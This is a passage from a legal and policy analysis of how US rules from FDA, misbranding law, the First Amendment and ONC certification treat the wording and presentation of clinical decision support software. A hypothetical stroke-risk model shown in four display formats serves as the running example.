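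Another difficulty is that the exception applies to a software function, while the number of appropriate options varies by patient. One of FDA's examples suggests a solution. Diagnostic software may show several possibilities for some patients and a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A treatment tool could presumably do the same, but its developer would need a defensible rule for when to show only one option.

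### Why a single answer has weaker legal protection

Lawyers describe the exception differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software with a singular recommendation can now count as non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that the software still fails criterion 3 and that FDA is choosing not to regulate it. This stricter reading is better because FDA repeats in the 2026 guidance that a specific output or directive fails the criterion.

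Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why FDA used enforcement discretion instead of broadening its reading of criterion 3. The practical result for developers is the same for now, but FDA can withdraw its discretion if it thinks that necessary. FDA published the January revision without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

Software that gives a single recommendation depends on a policy that FDA may revise, but software that offers a list of options and meets all four criteria is protected by statute. In most cases, FDA can bring the protected software back under the device rules only by finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish the finding, the evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. Congress made separate exceptions for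 software that meets the criteria for class III, the most strictly regulated class of device, and for software used in making and transfusing blood.

Part of the dispute is over Congress's use of the plural "recommendations". Covington reports that FDA's 2022 approach appeared to give that word significant weight in requiring a list. Many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended, and the statute gives them some support. In the paragraph on bringing software back under the device rules, Congress told FDA to consider whether a professional can review the basis of "the information or treatment recommendation", in the singular. That paragraph also covers other kinds of software, so the wording does not settle the matter, but it weakens the argument from the plural.

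### What a clinician must be able to review

Criterion 4 is the part of the exclusion that deals with information a clinician can check. The statute does not explain what it takes to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. FDA's answer is that clinicians need enough understandable information, and enough time, to rely on their own judgment instead of primarily on the software. It recommends giving them:

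- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality of data they require;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies; and
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values.

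Under these recommendations, only the facts about the individual patient belong in the software's output. Developers may put everything else in the labeling, where a physician busy prescribing may never see it. They may also take a different approach, as long as it enables independent review.

Two of FDA's examples show that software with the same form of output can be classified differently depending on what it discloses. In both, the software searches a database of clinical studies and gives a clinician a prioritized list of authorized treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer software can be non-device CDS. It provides the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression software is a device because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the studies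 that best match the patient or the warnings on the drugs' labels.

A third example is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and states the intended use clearly. Despite the large dataset and the list of options, FDA still counts the software as a device because clinicians can't tell which facts from the record it considers, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation.

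Full study reports could easily overwhelm a physician, so in its 2026 guidance FDA now advises developers to present information "in a manner that promotes usability and avoids information overload", with the most decision-relevant details first and more available as appropriate. This is the closest the agency comes in the guidance to a recommendation about order and emphasis, but it covers the explanation, not the wording of the recommendation itself. FDA also does not specify which details matter most. For the stroke model, a developer could put the size of the validation study at the top and the missing bleeding history one click away, and claim to have followed the advice.

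FDA's remark that some developers may need usability testing also falls under this criterion. The 2022 version included the same remark. FDA did not explain in either version which cases it had in mind, how many clinicians to test or what result would be good enough.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet criterion 4, even when its disclosure is excellent, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output independently. A sepsis alarm is a device for this reason, among others. Both AI displays in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues were probably devices too, including the one without recommendations, because the surgeons and physicians had only minutes to act. FDA also considers the level of automation under this criterion, but gives no scale for measuring it.

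Covington points out that FDA has not defined "time critical." In its examples, FDA treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device, but not software that predicts death within 90 days of a transplant. The examples don't settle whether software that predicts an event within two weeks is a device. FDA's examples of devices also include software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure, partly because it supports time-critical decisions, but FDA doesn't specify how far ahead that software predicts.

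### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

FDA had changed its approach once before. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), the agency dropped its 2019 draft's idea of classifying software by whether it "drives" or "informs" clinical management. The final 2022 guidance used conditions about options, directives and urgency instead. The table compares the 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), with the version FDA reissued on January 29, 2026.

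| Point | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of options | Meet criterion 3 | Meet criterion 3 |
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score or probability | Counts as a specific output, so fails criterion 3 | FDA deleted that statement and gives several risk predictions as examples of enforcement discretion |
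| Time-critical use | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4; some examples still cite criterion 3 as well |
| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3, as a danger of single outputs and of urgency | Discussed under criterion 4, as a danger that grows with urgency |
| Account of the algorithm | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |
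| Layout of the explanation | No advice on overload | Decision-relevant information first |
| Usability testing | May be necessary in some cases | Same sentence |
| Medical information (criterion 2) | Information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | May also include other information if accepted sources support its relevance |

When FDA changed its treatment of urgency in the January 6 version, it left at least one statement about time-critical use under criterion 3. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) suggested that this might be an oversight. The January 29 correction removed such references from two pages. Urgent software is a device in either version, so the effect on developers is small.

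The change on automation bias was more important. In 2022, FDA gave a psychological reason for preferring lists, writing that automation bias may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output or solution", because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. FDA removed that passage from the 2026 guidance. A specific output still fails criterion 3, but FDA now gives no behavioral reason and discusses automation bias only in connection with independent review and lack of time.

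FDA cited the same source in both versions, a 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decision support. In 2022 FDA cited it for the claim about single outputs, but now cites it for the claim about urgency, which better matches the paper's title. Cooley objects that FDA relies on this one aerospace publication, which predates the widespread use of smartphones. The citation is thin support, but FDA could have also cited more recent clinical studies, such as the crisis-line experiment and Jabbour's.

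Two cancer examples show how closely device status can now depend on wording. In 2022, FDA's examples of device software included software that identified a specific approved chemotherapy drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy result. FDA has removed that example. Its examples of software that can be non-device CDS now include a function that uses the same kinds of information to tell a clinician that the patient belongs to the population for which FDA approved a particular drug. The new version has firmer grounds because it must follow the approved labeling, but a busy oncologist could easily read either output as a suggestion to prescribe the drug.

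### The four stroke displays

The stroke model shows how FDA's criteria apply to different presentations of the same estimate. In this example, the model uses only the written record and ordinary laboratory results, only physicians use it, and its developer supplies everything FDA recommends under criterion 4. The table gives the most likely status of each display, though FDA has not ruled on this invented product.

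| Display | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** "Start an anticoagulant" | Device | Device, but FDA would not enforce if an anticoagulant is the only clinically appropriate option |
| **B.** Ranked list with reasons | Non-device CDS | Non-device CDS |
| **C.** "Elevated stroke risk" | Device | Probably enforcement discretion |
| **D.** 5% chance of a stroke, or 95% chance of none | Device | Probably enforcement discretion |

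Display B is the easiest case because both versions of the guidance use a prioritized list of treatments for atrial fibrillation as an example of output that meets criterion 3.

The 2022 guidance treated the percentage as strictly as the instruction. FDA regarded a risk probability as a specific output, even though it left the choice of treatment entirely to the physician. The guidance treated a list headed by an anticoagulant less strictly. It therefore did not follow the distinction between directive and descriptive outputs, because the percentage was the most descriptive of the three displays.

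The 2026 guidance is more favorable to the number in display D, which closely resembles one of FDA's examples of enforcement discretion, software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Display D also makes a prediction a year ahead, as the lung transplant example does. The exception fits the number awkwardly, since a risk estimate contains no option that could be the only appropriate one. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that FDA stops short of stating that risk scores can satisfy criterion 3, so the status of display D, like that of the flag in display C, depends mostly on its resemblance to the examples.

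Whether the exception covers display A depends on the patient. If the implant, or waiting and reviewing in six months, would be a reasonable choice for this woman, an anticoagulant is not the only appropriate option and the exception does not apply. The developer's own display B would be evidence against a claim that it is the only one. If guidelines and her circumstances left no real alternative, FDA would not enforce, at least if the developer could also maintain that "start" is not meant to direct the physician's judgment. "Consider an anticoagulant" would be closer to the language of FDA's examples. In the guidance, FDA does not ask developers to study whether that wording would change what physicians do.

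The unrecorded brain hemorrhage makes criterion 4 harder to meet with display A than with display D. FDA recommends that the inputs behind a software recommendation not omit material information. A history of bleeding is clearly material to whether she should take an anticoagulant, but may matter much less to an estimate of stroke risk. A developer who adds an instruction to the number therefore needs to show more of the patient's situation, even if the model stays the same. FDA also wants the output to reveal unknowns such as missing data. That would help if the software required a bleeding history and the field was empty, but not if the record listed no hemorrhage, because the software could not detect that anything was missing.

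Several differences in presentation have no clear effect on legal status. FDA's discussion of criteria 3 and 4 does not distinguish a 5% chance of a stroke from a 95% chance of no stroke. A ranked list is still a ranked list if the order form beside it is pre-filled with the first drug and dose. FDA could object that the pre-filled form directs the physician's judgment or raises the level of automation, but it gives no example of such a form. A hospital protocol of prescribing to everyone whose risk is above 2% probably would not change the status of the vendor's software, because the criteria concern the purpose of the software function.

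### A rule about form and intention

Under the Cures Act exclusion, a developer can change a product's legal status by changing how it presents its output, such as by replacing a single directive with a list, even if the model and its reported accuracy stay the same. Criterion 4 adds a disclosure requirement, with some advice on layout.

But the rule only decides whether the product is a device. A developer can still sell a product with display A if it complies with the device requirements, including any review before sale. Nor does the rule mean that FDA has found display B to be good for patients. If display B meets all four criteria, it is generally outside FDA's device authority, so its developer avoids an FDA check of both the display and the model's accuracy before sale.

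Developers usually make this judgment themselves, and they need to show very little about how clinicians behave. Congress based the test on whether the maker intends to enable review and whether it intends clinicians to rely primarily on the recommendation. Two products could have identical explanations behind a "Why?" button, yet physicians might press it in 60% of cases with one product and 2% with the other. Both makers could sincerely intend to enable review and have supplied everything on FDA's list. The 2% figure might lead FDA to doubt that maker's stated intentions, but FDA does not ask for the figure in its guidance.

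Even frequent use of the button would not show whether physicians reject bad recommendations. A physician can read an explanation and still accept wrong advice, and the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did not clearly protect clinicians from biased predictions. Usability testing under criterion 4 might show that physicians can find and understand the basis for a recommendation, but a developer would have to include some bad recommendations in the test to learn whether physicians reject them.

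One of FDA's two ways to examine the effects of excluded software is its power to bring that software back under the device rules. Congress told the agency to consider several factors when using this power, including whether professionals have "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the output, the setting in which they use the software, and the harm that would follow if it did "not perform as intended". The last factor fits a miscalculated risk better than a correct risk that physicians misread, though the broader finding of serious adverse health consequences could cover either.

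FDA can also look at excluded software when it is part of a larger product. Suppose a company combines an ECG reader, which is a device, with a list of treatments that meets the four criteria. FDA cannot regulate the list as a device, but it may assess how the list affects the ECG reader's safety and effectiveness. This gives reviewers a legal basis for asking how the list affects what clinicians do with the reader's results.

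### The argument over single recommendations

Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports a good practical objection from critics of the 2022 guidance, who complained that FDA forced developers "to engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines clearly pointed to one course. A developer with one sound recommendation had to either submit to device regulation or display worse options alongside it.

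Padding a list of recommendations could harm patients. Suppose only one drug is right for a group of patients, and the developer adds two inferior drugs to make a list. If physicians chose one of the added drugs in 4% of cases, 40 of every 1,000 patients would get worse treatment because of the product's legal status. The 4% is hypothetical, but there is no good evidence that the true figure is zero, or that the longer list would make physicians more careful. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted wrong answers more often from a ranked list than from a single diagnosis. The comparison did not isolate the effect of layout, but it makes the list a weak basis for a safety rule.

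The old rule may also have discouraged useful products. National Law Review reports a concern, shared by former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, that developers would limit what their software could do to avoid costly regulation. Patients would be worse off if the limited product was less accurate or harder to use.

One argument against the 2026 change is FDA's former reasoning that a single answer invites physicians to stop looking. The crisis-line experiment gives that some support, although it compared instructions with flags, not with lists. FDA's condition that the recommendation be the only clinically appropriate option offers limited protection. A recommendation for the wrong drug fails that condition and so falls outside the exception. But the developer has to decide in advance whether the exception applies, and software that is confidently wrong will look much the same to the developer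 as software that has found the one right answer. The developer may discover the mistake only after a physician has followed the advice.

Gonzalez and Newberger welcome some of the loosening and accept that FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them. The concern is greater for directive outputs, because an instruction that physicians follow readily can lead to worse results than a flag if the model is often wrong. For products under the 2026 exception, FDA asks developers to describe their validation results to clinicians, but it does not check before sale whether the model is accurate enough for a single recommendation to help.

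Restoring the list requirement would not fix that, since FDA does not check the accuracy of non-device lists either. A developer could reduce the risk of over-reliance by naming the main alternatives and explaining why they do not suit the patient. This would give the physician something specific to dispute without implying that the alternatives are equally good. The guidance allows such a display but does not specifically recommend it, and a developer can qualify for the same exception by showing only the recommendation and the required background.

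## Do US labeling rules reach wording, order and emphasis on the screen?

US labeling rules clearly cover the manuals, warnings and brochures that come with clinical software, but it is unsettled whether they cover the recommendation on the screen. Even if they do, a display can steer physicians without the misleading statements or hard-to-find warnings that the rules prohibit.

These rules are part of misbranding law, which forbids companies to put a drug or device on the interstate market if its labeling breaks certain requirements. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* excludes from the term "device" the software functions that Congress exempted in the Cures Act. If the stroke model's ranked list meets all four criteria for non-device CDS, misbranding law does not apply to it, even if the list is misleading. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against deceptive marketing.

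Software under FDA's single-recommendation exception is still a device, so the labeling rules apply to it, but FDA does not intend to enforce them against it. In practice, the rules matter most for software that FDA actively regulates, such as a version of the stroke model that reads ECG tracings.

### Is a recommendation part of the labeling?

Section 201(m) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines labeling to include written matter "upon" a product or accompanying it. A sentence on a screen is written matter, and it is arguably upon the software that displays it. The definition does not exclude words that a product generates while it runs.

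In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Chapter 5*, the Supreme Court held that literature can be "accompanying" a product without being shipped with it. Kordel sold health products and shipped some of the literature about them separately. The Court counted that literature as labeling because it had the same origin and destination as the products and buyers had no other source of advice on how to use them.

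That reasoning fits a manual better than a recommendation. A manual explains how to use the software, whereas "start an anticoagulant" is the software's output, like a thermometer's reading. A "Why?" panel that describes the model's inputs and validation results is more likely to be labeling because it explains the product, even though it appears on the same screen as the recommendation.

FDA regulations already require some labeling on screens. Under 21 CFR 801.50, stand-alone device software must show its unique identifier in plain text, either at startup or through a menu command such as "About". But that identifier is the same for every patient, so the rule doesn't settle whether labeling also includes recommendations that vary by patient.

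Treating every recommendation as labeling could create a practical problem. Under section 502(a), in the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a device is misbranded if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular". Suppose a model gives the right advice for 90 of every 100 patients. If its output is labeling, each of the other ten recommendations might make the device misbranded, even if the maker disclosed the error rate and FDA knew the rate when it authorized the product. A court could avoid this result by reading each output as an estimate subject to the disclosed error rate. That reading works for "5% chance of a stroke" but is strained for an unqualified instruction.

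FDA seems to separate a device's output from its labeling in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency asks makers to submit examples of the output as part of the user interface, and to explain in the labeling what the output means. It also suggests using on-screen information and alerts "in addition to device labeling" to communicate risks. This implies that the recommendation is usually not labeling, although FDA does not say so directly.

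### When a drug company supplies the software

FDA takes a much broader view of labeling for software that a drug company distributes for use with its own prescription drugs. In a draft policy, FDA (2023) classified everything such software presents to a patient, caregiver or health care practitioner as drug labeling, including sounds and screen displays that change. This classification applied whether or not the software was also a device.

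FDA issued the final version on October 20, 2026. In its announcement, FDA (2026) said it would treat most of what companion apps display as promotional material. Under the 2023 draft, promotional labeling must be truthful, balance a drug's benefits against its risks and reveal material facts. Companies must also send it to FDA when they first distribute it.

Suppose the maker of an anticoagulant gives physicians the stroke model, and the screen displays the claim that the drug cuts stroke risk by 60%. Under FDA's approach, that claim is labeling for the drug, and the company must balance it with information about the risk of bleeding. If an unaffiliated software firm displays the same claim, the 2023 draft does not apply, though physicians may react to the claim in the same way.

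The legal theory is open to dispute even for drug companies. AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance* says commenters objected that FDA appeared to call the output labeling because it accompanies a drug, not because it is labeling in its own right. They argued that this might exceed the term's legal scope. The theory would be even harder to apply to independent developers, whose software doesn't come with any particular drug.

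### What the provisions require

The table gives the most plausible reading of each provision for software that is a device.

| Provision | What it governs | Manuals, warnings and brochures | The recommendation on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201(m) | What counts as labeling | Covered | Unsettled |
| 201(n) and 502(a) | False or misleading statements, designs and omissions | Covered | Covered only if it is labeling |
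| 502(c) | Prominence and clarity of required information | Covered | Not covered directly, but it may not crowd out a required warning in the same labeling |
| 502(f) and 21 CFR part 801 | Directions, warnings and information for professionals | Covered | Not covered directly, but the labeling may have to explain how to use it safely |

Section 201(n) comes closest to a rule on framing. In deciding whether labeling is misleading, a court must consider what the labeling suggests "by statement, word, design, device, or any combination thereof". "Device" here means a graphic such as an emblem, since Congress specified that the medical definition does not apply in 201(n). The court must also consider whether the labeling omits material facts, including facts about the consequences of customary use.

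A brochure for the stroke software could break this rule by saying that an anticoagulant "cuts stroke risk by 60%." The figure may be accurate, but the claim omits the absolute risks and the added risk of bleeding. Under 21 CFR 801.6, a misleading claim about another product, including a drug, also makes a device misbranded. The software's maker could therefore be liable for overstating the benefits of an anticoagulant that it doesn't sell.

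Either version of display D is much harder to call misleading, because both are true and a physician can work out one from the other. The choice between them may change decisions, but a statement can influence people without deceiving them. An instruction that is right for the patient is also hard to call misleading, even if physicians follow it more readily than a flag.

The order in which a screen lists treatments is easier to challenge when it implies something false. If the developer ranked treatments by how much their makers paid while the screen suggested a ranking by benefit, that would be misleading by design. A pre-filled order form is harder to challenge because it makes no clear claim that could be false, even though it may steer a physician more strongly than any sentence.

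Section 502(c) deals with emphasis. It requires that any information the act mandates in labeling be prominent compared with the other words and designs, and be written so that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand it under customary conditions of purchase and use. FDA's regulation on prominence, 21 CFR 801.15, lists ways a required statement can fail this standard, including small type, poor contrast and crowding by other material.

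Of these provisions, 502(c) depends most on behavior, because its standard is what an ordinary person is likely to read and understand. For software that only physicians use, that person is presumably an ordinary physician. FDA could argue that a required bleeding warning fails the standard if it is on page 40 of a manual that nobody opens during a clinic. But the section covers only required information. No provision requires the software to state both the chance of having a stroke and the chance of avoiding one, so 502(c) does not govern which one it shows. The standard also does not cover whether information affects decisions once people understand it. In Parikh and colleagues' experiment, oncologists revised their beliefs about prognosis but barely changed their decisions.

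In section 502(n), Congress requires television and radio advertisements to consumers for prescription drugs to present the major statement of side effects in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The general labeling provisions for devices have no matching requirement of neutrality. A lawyer could reasonably infer that Congress knows how to regulate tone and has not done so for clinical software.

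Section 502(f) requires adequate directions for use, along with warnings against dangerous uses "in such manner and form, as are necessary for the protection of users". The word "form" gives FDA some control over presentation, although in the stroke example the user is the physician and the patient is the one who needs protection. 21 CFR 801.5 defines adequate directions as those that let a layperson use the device safely and for its intended purposes. A prescription device can instead be exempt under 801.109, which requires enough information for a licensed practitioner to do so.

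These are directions for using the software, so they do not dictate the wording of its advice, but they could affect what physicians do with it. The labeling might have to include an instruction to check for past bleeding before acting on a recommendation, which would help the woman with the unrecorded hemorrhage if her physician read it. If the manual instead instructed physicians to prescribe whenever the software displayed "start", FDA could invoke section 502(j), which covers products that are dangerous when used as the labeling suggests.

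The maker largely decides where physicians find this information. For prescription devices used by health care facilities or professionals, Section 502(f) lets companies provide the required labeling solely in electronic form, as long as users can get a free paper copy on request. A maker could put a warning beside each recommendation or in a PDF opened from the help menu. Section 502(f) gives no preference to on-screen warnings, although 502(c) still requires the warning to be prominent.

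### What FDA's 2025 draft would add

FDA recommends far more specific content for AI labeling in the draft than the statute requires. The labeling would state that the device uses AI and explain its role, its inputs, what its output means and how much of the work it automates. It would also describe:

- where the development and test data came from, how many patients they covered and who those patients were;
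- how well the device performed, with confidence intervals and separate results for important groups of patients;
- known limitations, such as having few examples of a rare form of a disease in the training data; and
- any settings the hospital can change, when each is appropriate and how a user can tell which one is active.

The recommendation on settings bears on presentation. If a hospital can move the stroke model's cut-off from 2% to 4%, a physician who sees no flag needs to know which cut-off is in use. At 4%, an unflagged patient could have a risk of 3.9%, about twice the highest risk an unflagged patient could have at 2%.

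FDA wants all this information in a format and at a reading level that suit the intended users, so that they can find important information quickly. Makers may organize it in a model card or use another format. The agency includes an example of a basic card and a completed one in appendices. A model card describes the model in general, not any one recommendation.

In the section on risk assessment, FDA advises makers to consider the risk that users will misread the device's results, and to explain which parts of the interface control that risk. For example, a maker might identify "physicians treat the flag as an order" as a hazard and add a line listing reasons not to prescribe. The maker could check whether the line works through usability testing, which FDA discusses in a separate appendix.

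FDA issued the draft on January 7, 2025, and has not yet finalized it. FDA put the final version on the B-list, for lower-priority documents, in its fiscal 2026 agenda. It then moved the document to the top group for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Like FDA's other guidance, the final version would not be binding.

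### AI Facts labels

The most developed case for binding standards is *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, by the law professor Sara Gerke (2023). Gerke argues that no device labeling regulation is designed for AI, and that FDA has set specific labeling requirements for only a few AI products, case by case. She proposes that every AI device's label give eleven types of information, including the type of model, intended uses, validation results, dataset details and limitations. If a model continued to learn after sale, its label would change with it.

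Gerke (2025), in *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices*, also uses food labeling as a model. She proposes a full "AI Facts label", like the nutrition table on the back of a cereal box, and a shorter front-of-package label that gives users a quick summary, as some countries require for food. An app would build on the same system. Gerke also proposes labeling requirements for AI-generated content.

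The 2023 article opens with an invented case that shows the value of these labels and their main weakness. A dermatologist photographs the moles of Alicia, a 46-year-old Black woman, and the software displays "No skin cancer detected. Reassess in twelve months." It has missed an early melanoma because its developer trained it mostly on images of white skin. The developer did not disclose this in the labeling.

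An AI Facts label would describe the training data to the dermatologist, which might be enough to prompt a second look. But the screen would still show "No skin cancer detected", with the same implied certainty for Alicia as for a patient whose skin resembled the training images. The dermatologist would have to remember the label, perhaps months after reading it, realize that it mattered for Alicia and discount a reassuring message. The instruction to wait twelve months would also be just as directive.

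Labels can still help hospitals choose between products. A hospital committee has time to compare datasets and error rates, and FDA's 2025 draft counts administrators who decide how to deploy a device among its users. Better information could keep a poor model out of the clinic, which would help more than any change to its wording. Gerke also recognizes the limits of labels and asks when disclosure stops being an excuse for selling a poorly designed device.

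A developer could reduce the problem by moving the relevant fact from the label into the output, where the physician would see it when reading the patient's result. Suppose the skin cancer tool detects 90% of melanomas in lighter skin and 60% in darker skin. Alicia's result could then read "No cancer detected, but this tool misses about 4 in 10 melanomas in darker skin."

Front-of-package labels need testing for a different reason. A summary is itself a form of presentation, and a favorable grade could make physicians trust every recommendation more, including those for patients for whom the model performs poorly. Food labels also help shoppers choose each product, whereas physicians rarely choose the software and may see hundreds of its recommendations after someone else has bought it.

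### Free speech

A manufacturer could challenge a rule on wording under the First Amendment because the rule restricts or compels words. Courts have not settled whether medical software's advice about a particular patient counts as the manufacturer's speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned the sale of data on physicians' prescribing, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Advice in a printed textbook on when to start an anticoagulant would have strong protection, and a manufacturer could argue that the same advice from software deserves it too.

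There are good arguments, however, for treating a dose calculation as a function of the product and not as the developer's opinion, and a court might accept them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. In a concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform's owners express anything when they leave decisions about content to an AI tool.

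If the output is speech, the rule's chances in court depend largely on whether it adds words or forbids them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. A rule requiring the stroke software to show both the 5% and the 95% would probably pass this test. The Court limited this doctrine in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

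A rule against the words "start an anticoagulant" would be harder to defend. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a restriction on lawful, non-misleading commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be a reasonable fit for it. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on advertising compounded drugs, partly because the government could have pursued its aims without restricting speech. A developer could argue that FDA should try requiring a line about alternatives before it bans instructions. The prohibition on misleading labeling is easier to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

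Litigation over graphic cigarette warnings suggests that courts may also want evidence. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected FDA's first set of pictures, partly because the agency had not shown that they would reduce smoking. FDA defended a later set as a way to improve public understanding of the health risks, and in 2024 another appeals court accepted those warnings as factual and uncontroversial. Showing that people understand a fact is easier than showing that they act on it. A regulator could therefore defend a clearer number format more easily than a rule meant to change prescribing, though changing prescribing may matter more to patients.

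Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to defend a restriction on advice by arguing that the advice is treatment. In *NIFLA*, the Court had already refused to recognize "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. Clinical software is different because a company sells it as a product and a rule against unsupported instructions need not favor any medical opinion. But FDA could no longer safely assume that courts will treat words as conduct just because they are part of care.

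*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is somewhat more favorable to regulators. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual material, and upheld it because the burden on adults' speech was incidental. The decision helps only a little here, because it rested on the state's power to keep such material from children. Texas had also required health warnings on the sites, but the Court did not review that requirement.

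FDA's best answer to a free-speech challenge is its authority over product safety. For devices that need authorization, the agency reviews whether the product as a whole, including the screen, is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If a display leads physicians to give anticoagulants to patients who then bleed, FDA can treat it as a design hazard, like a confusing keypad on an infusion pump. This argument holds whether or not the recommendation counts as labeling. It is strongest when FDA asks for evidence of how physicians respond and lets the maker choose the words, because any restriction would then rest on measured harm instead of a general objection to instructions.

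## What do US rules for health records software require of decision support?

Federal rules for health records software have required vendors to disclose facts about their predictive tools and to test whether clinicians can operate decision support. They have never required vendors to show that a recommendation's wording leads to good decisions. In October 2026 the government finalized a rule, known as HTI-5, that removes most of the disclosure requirement effective December 28.

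### Why certification reaches tools that FDA does not review

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies software for electronic health records. ONC calls the program voluntary in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5, 2026), but hospitals and many physicians need certified software to meet Medicare's requirements on electronic records and can lose part of their Medicare payments without it. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

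FDA's authority depends on whether software is a device, while ONC's depends on whether a vendor has put the software into a certified product. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives ONC's definition of a predictive decision support intervention as technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. The definition applies regardless of the tool's purpose or level of risk. The stroke model's ranked list, instruction, flag and percentage therefore all fall under ONC's rules, even if the Cures Act exempts the ranked list from FDA's.

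Covington (2026) explains that the disclosure duty applies only when a vendor supplies the predictive tool as part of certified software. If a hospital bought the stroke model from another company and connected it to its records system, the records vendor had to provide a place to enter the information, but nobody had to fill it in.

### What vendors had to disclose

ONC set out the current requirements in a rule called HTI-1, which it published in January 2024. The decision support criterion is at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), and vendors have had to meet it since January 2025. For each predictive tool, it lists 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, which cover:

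- who developed and paid for the tool, and what kind of output it produces;
- its intended use, patients, users and role in the decision;
- its known risks, and the situations in which clinicians should not rely on it;
- the training data, the use of variables such as race and sex, and any steps to make the results fair;
- how well it performed, including on data from elsewhere, and any studies of its effect on patients; and
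- how the developer will monitor and update it.

A shorter list applies to interventions that follow rules written from evidence, such as a reminder based on a guideline.

Two of the 31 attributes concern how directive a tool is. The vendor had to state whether the output was a prediction, a recommendation or something else, and whether the tool should inform, augment or replace the clinician's management of the patient. For the stroke model, the vendor would enter "prediction" on the card for display D and "recommendation" for display A. The vendor could choose either display, as long as it filled in the card correctly.

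The attribute on patient outcomes is for references to studies of how well the tool reduced deaths, complications or time in the hospital. A vendor without such studies could indicate that the information was not available.

The regulation requires the software to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the attributes in plain language. It does not require the attributes to appear beside the recommendation, so the physician treating the 74-year-old woman might have to look for them, or might not have access at all. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) nevertheless describes this access as a display for clinicians at the point of care.

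HTI-1 also required vendors to analyze and reduce risks in the predictive tools they supplied. The analysis had to cover validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Vendors had to set policies for how they obtained and used data, and publish a summary of these practices. Of these areas, intelligibility relates most directly to how a tool presents its recommendations. A vendor analyzing it could have examined whether physicians read "elevated stroke risk" as an order to prescribe, but the rule did not require an experiment to test this.

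### Usability testing for decision support

A separate criterion, safety-enhanced design (45 CFR 170.315(g)(3)), does require tests with users. Vendors must follow a user-centered design process and then carry out summative usability testing, which means testing the finished design, with at least ten people for each function. They report how many participants completed their tasks, what errors they made, how long they took and how satisfied they were.

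ONC's (b)(11) criterion, which covers decision support, is on its list of functions that need testing, along with electronic prescribing, medication orders and drug-interaction checks, so a test can also include pre-filled prescriptions. When ONC replaced its older decision support criterion with (b)(11), it told vendors to look for gaps in what users see and do and to update their testing where necessary, so they did not always have to start again.

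But the tests measure whether people can use the software. A tester might ask ten physicians to open the stroke alert, find the reasons for it and place an order. A physician who quickly prescribes an anticoagulant to the woman with the unrecorded hemorrhage has completed that task. The vendor has to test the decision support function but not every model that later runs through it, and it doesn't have to compare an instruction with a flag.

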